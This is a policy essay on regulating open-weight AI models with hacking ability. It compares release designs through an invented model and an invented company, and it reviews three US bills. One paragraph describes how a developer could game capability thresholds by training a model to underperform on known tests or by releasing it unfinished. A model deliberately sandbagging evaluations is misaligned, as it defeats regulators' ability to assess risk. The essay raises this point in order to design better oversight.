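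Applying the test to one model at a time can also miss a large improvement that arrives in small steps. On ExploitBench, Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 by about 8 points, and GLM-5.3 then beat K3 by about 22, by Zhipu's own count. A reviewer might well have approved K3, but GLM-5.3 would have been a much harder decision. If the same total gain of about 30 points had arrived in four roughly equal steps, every step might have passed. Reviewers need to look at the total change over the past year as well as the latest step.

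### Five designs and an invented American model

Sorrel is an invented open model from Fenwick, an invented American company with 80 employees. Fenwick has spent $400 million on AI over the past three years and had revenue of $30 million. Sorrel scores 60 percent on ExploitBench without its safeguards, while the best model already available for download scores 54 percent. Fenwick finishes Sorrel on February 1 and wants to publish the weights on March 1. The table shows what would happen under five designs.

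| Design | What happens to Sorrel | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary testing | CAISI tests it in February, and Fenwick decides what to do with the results | Fenwick can decline the test or ignore it |
| Capability threshold | Fenwick needs a full review only if Sorrel crosses a set line | The line may be in the wrong place |
| Staged access for defenders | Selected defenders use Sorrel in February, and everyone gets the weights in March | Defenders may find more flaws than maintainers can patch |
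| Notice period | Fenwick announces its plans and test scores on February 1, then publishes on March 1 | Nobody outside the company may get to test the model |
| Required approval | Fenwick keeps the weights private until an agency agrees to their release | A slow or mistaken agency could stop a useful model |

Voluntary testing would probably work well for Sorrel. CAISI completed its assessment of GLM-5.2 in 22 days, so it could give Fenwick the results a few days before March 1. The results would most likely show that Sorrel is slightly better than what attackers already have. Fenwick could publish the model on time and tell nervous customers that the government had tested it. CAISI would also have to test versions of Sorrel that it had trained further.

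The threshold determines who faces the other rules. If it is a fixed score of 57 percent, Sorrel needs a full review even though attackers can already download a model that is nearly as good. If it is ten points above the best available open model, Sorrel is exempt, but a version that scored 75 would not be. The second rule follows marginal risk more closely, but it would let a series of small increases add up to a large one without any review. To limit this, an agency could also require a review for any model that scores more than, for example, 25 points above the best open model of a year earlier.

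Any threshold gives developers a reason to score just below it. Fenwick could train Sorrel to do badly on the known test, or publish the model slightly unfinished and let users complete the training. Private tests would make it harder to train for a low score, but evasion through unfinished releases is difficult to prevent without reviewing far more models.

Staged access is the only design in the table that directly helps people fix flaws before attackers get the model. Fenwick should offer Sorrel to defenders as an online service in February and keep the weights to itself. If it instead sent the weights to 50 organizations, and each had an independent 1 percent chance of leaking them, the chance of at least one leak would be about 39 percent. With an online service, Fenwick could also watch for misuse, although the defenders would have to share their code with Fenwick for a month.

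A month of early access is a short time to find and patch bugs. Maintainers already receive more valid bug reports than they can handle, so another powerful scanner might mainly lengthen their backlog. Early access would achieve more if it focused on a few widely used programs and came with engineers to write patches. Limiting access to large banks and technology companies would leave out the volunteers who maintain much of the code.

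A notice period imposes little burden and is hard to object to. Fenwick would publish its planned release date, test results and a contact address. A hospital's software supplier could use the month to bring forward some updates, and other researchers could question Fenwick's tests. But the notice would depend on Fenwick's own measurements unless the company also gave someone else access to the model. It also would not stop Fenwick from releasing a plainly dangerous model.

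Required approval is the strongest design and the most expensive. If Fenwick spends $10 million a month on staff and computing, a 90-day delay costs it $30 million, or three years of its revenue. That is a lot of money for very little security when the model has a six-point lead. If Sorrel scored 85 percent and could attack well-defended networks, the cost would seem much more reasonable, and Fenwick's commercial interest in publishing would be a good reason not to let it decide alone.

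The best policy is probably to offer testing to any open developer that wants it and to require a period of staged access for the few models above a moving threshold. The government should be able to extend that period if it publishes a reason and the developer can appeal. Sorrel would be released on March 1. A model far ahead of the others would be released later, after defenders had used it, and an agency would have to justify each further month. These rules would not delay foreign models, so the threshold should rise automatically when a foreign developer publishes a stronger model.

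### What the three bills would change

Congress had three major proposals for regulating frontier AI at the beginning of December. Hashim and colleagues report that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. Their comparison does not discuss open weights, and the effects on open developers depend largely on how the bills define their terms.

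| Bill | Main requirement before release | Who would test | Likely treatment of open weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Risk plans and audits for large developers, without binding federal safety standards | Licensed private organizations | The July text treats publishing weights as a possible reason for a new risk assessment |
| MONITOR Act | Government approval for advanced models | Independent organizations | Publishing weights would presumably need approval |
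| SAFE AI Act | Compliance with federal safety standards | Government evaluators inside companies | Publishing weights would presumably count as deployment |

The July version of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) deals with weights most directly. It defines deployment as making a model available to others for "use, modification, copying, or combination with other software", which describes an open release. It also lists publishing weights as an example of a substantial modification, a change in deployment that requires a new assessment of catastrophic risk. A large company that first offered a model as a closed service could not simply reuse its old assessment when it published the weights. This would close the gap in the August framework for models that start closed and are opened later.

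The bill's main duties would not apply to most small developers of open models. The bill defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. A "large frontier developer" must also have had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI over the previous three years. If Fenwick trained Sorrel with twice the threshold amount of computing, Sorrel would be a frontier model, but Fenwick would be too small to have to publish a risk plan or hire an auditor.

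The revenue test works poorly for open developers. A company could raise $2 billion, spend all of it on a powerful model, give the model away and earn less than $50 million. It would count as small, however dangerous the model was. The July text would let the regulator raise these thresholds but not lower them, so the regulator also could not cover a model that was trained with less computing but could hack well. A rule based on measured ability would cover both models.

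The bill comes close to writing the marginal-risk question into law. For weapons, including cyber weapons, a model creates catastrophic risk only if it provides help that is "not publicly available". The bill also excludes information available in substantially similar form "from a source other than a foundation model". Fenwick could therefore point to a textbook or a public exploit to show that Sorrel added nothing. It is less clear whether Fenwick could point to GLM-5.3. The phrase "not publicly available" suggests that it could, because anyone can download that model, but the exclusion doesn't cover information from another AI model. The answer would decide many cases, so Congress should settle the question before a court has to.

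The definition of catastrophe also fits open models badly. It covers only a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. If a thousand criminals used Sorrel to attack a thousand clinics and each attack did $2 million in damage, the total would be $2 billion, but no single attack would come near the threshold. Damage from an open model could easily be spread out this way because many unconnected people can run it.

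The July bill had sponsors from both parties, and the office of Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, said it would create a uniform national standard to prevent a patchwork of state rules. In November, Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a revision without Obernolte's formal support. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the revision adds a category of catastrophic risk from AI that improves itself and sets a federal minimum that states could exceed. Stricter state rules could be hard for open developers, since anyone in any state can download published weights. The revision may also have changed the July definitions.

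Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3, according to Targeted News Service. Hashim and colleagues describe it as a full licensing system that would in effect formalize the administration's current approach. That approach exempts open developers, so the bill could be a much bigger change for them. If the bill treats publishing weights as a release, a developer of an advanced open model would need approval for the first time, though Sorrel might not be advanced enough to require approval.

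The SAFE AI Act is the only one of the three with formal sponsors from both parties. Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican, released an outline in November and a discussion draft on December 2. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes civil penalties and "targeted emergency authority" to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger. Under the draft, government evaluators would test a model before the company used it internally or released it.

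Testing before internal use would suit open models well, because the developer still has every copy at that stage. An emergency order would be much less useful after publication, because it could not reach the copies people had already downloaded.

The draft's liability rules could matter even more to Fenwick than the tests. They would hold developers responsible when their models take unintended actions against third parties. Fenwick could not switch off a copy on a stranger's computer to limit the damage. If a user removed Sorrel's safeguards, trained it further and lost control of it, a court would have to decide whether Fenwick was still responsible for the harm. A clear rule that moves liability to whoever made the dangerous change would protect careful developers, but it should not cover a developer that published a model after its own tests had shown the same danger.

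Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect 18 months after it became law, which is at least twice as long as open models currently take to match the abilities of closed ones. None of the three bills is likely to pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, so the sponsors will probably have to reintroduce them. That would be a convenient time to add a section on open weights, starting with whether the baseline includes open models that anyone can already download.
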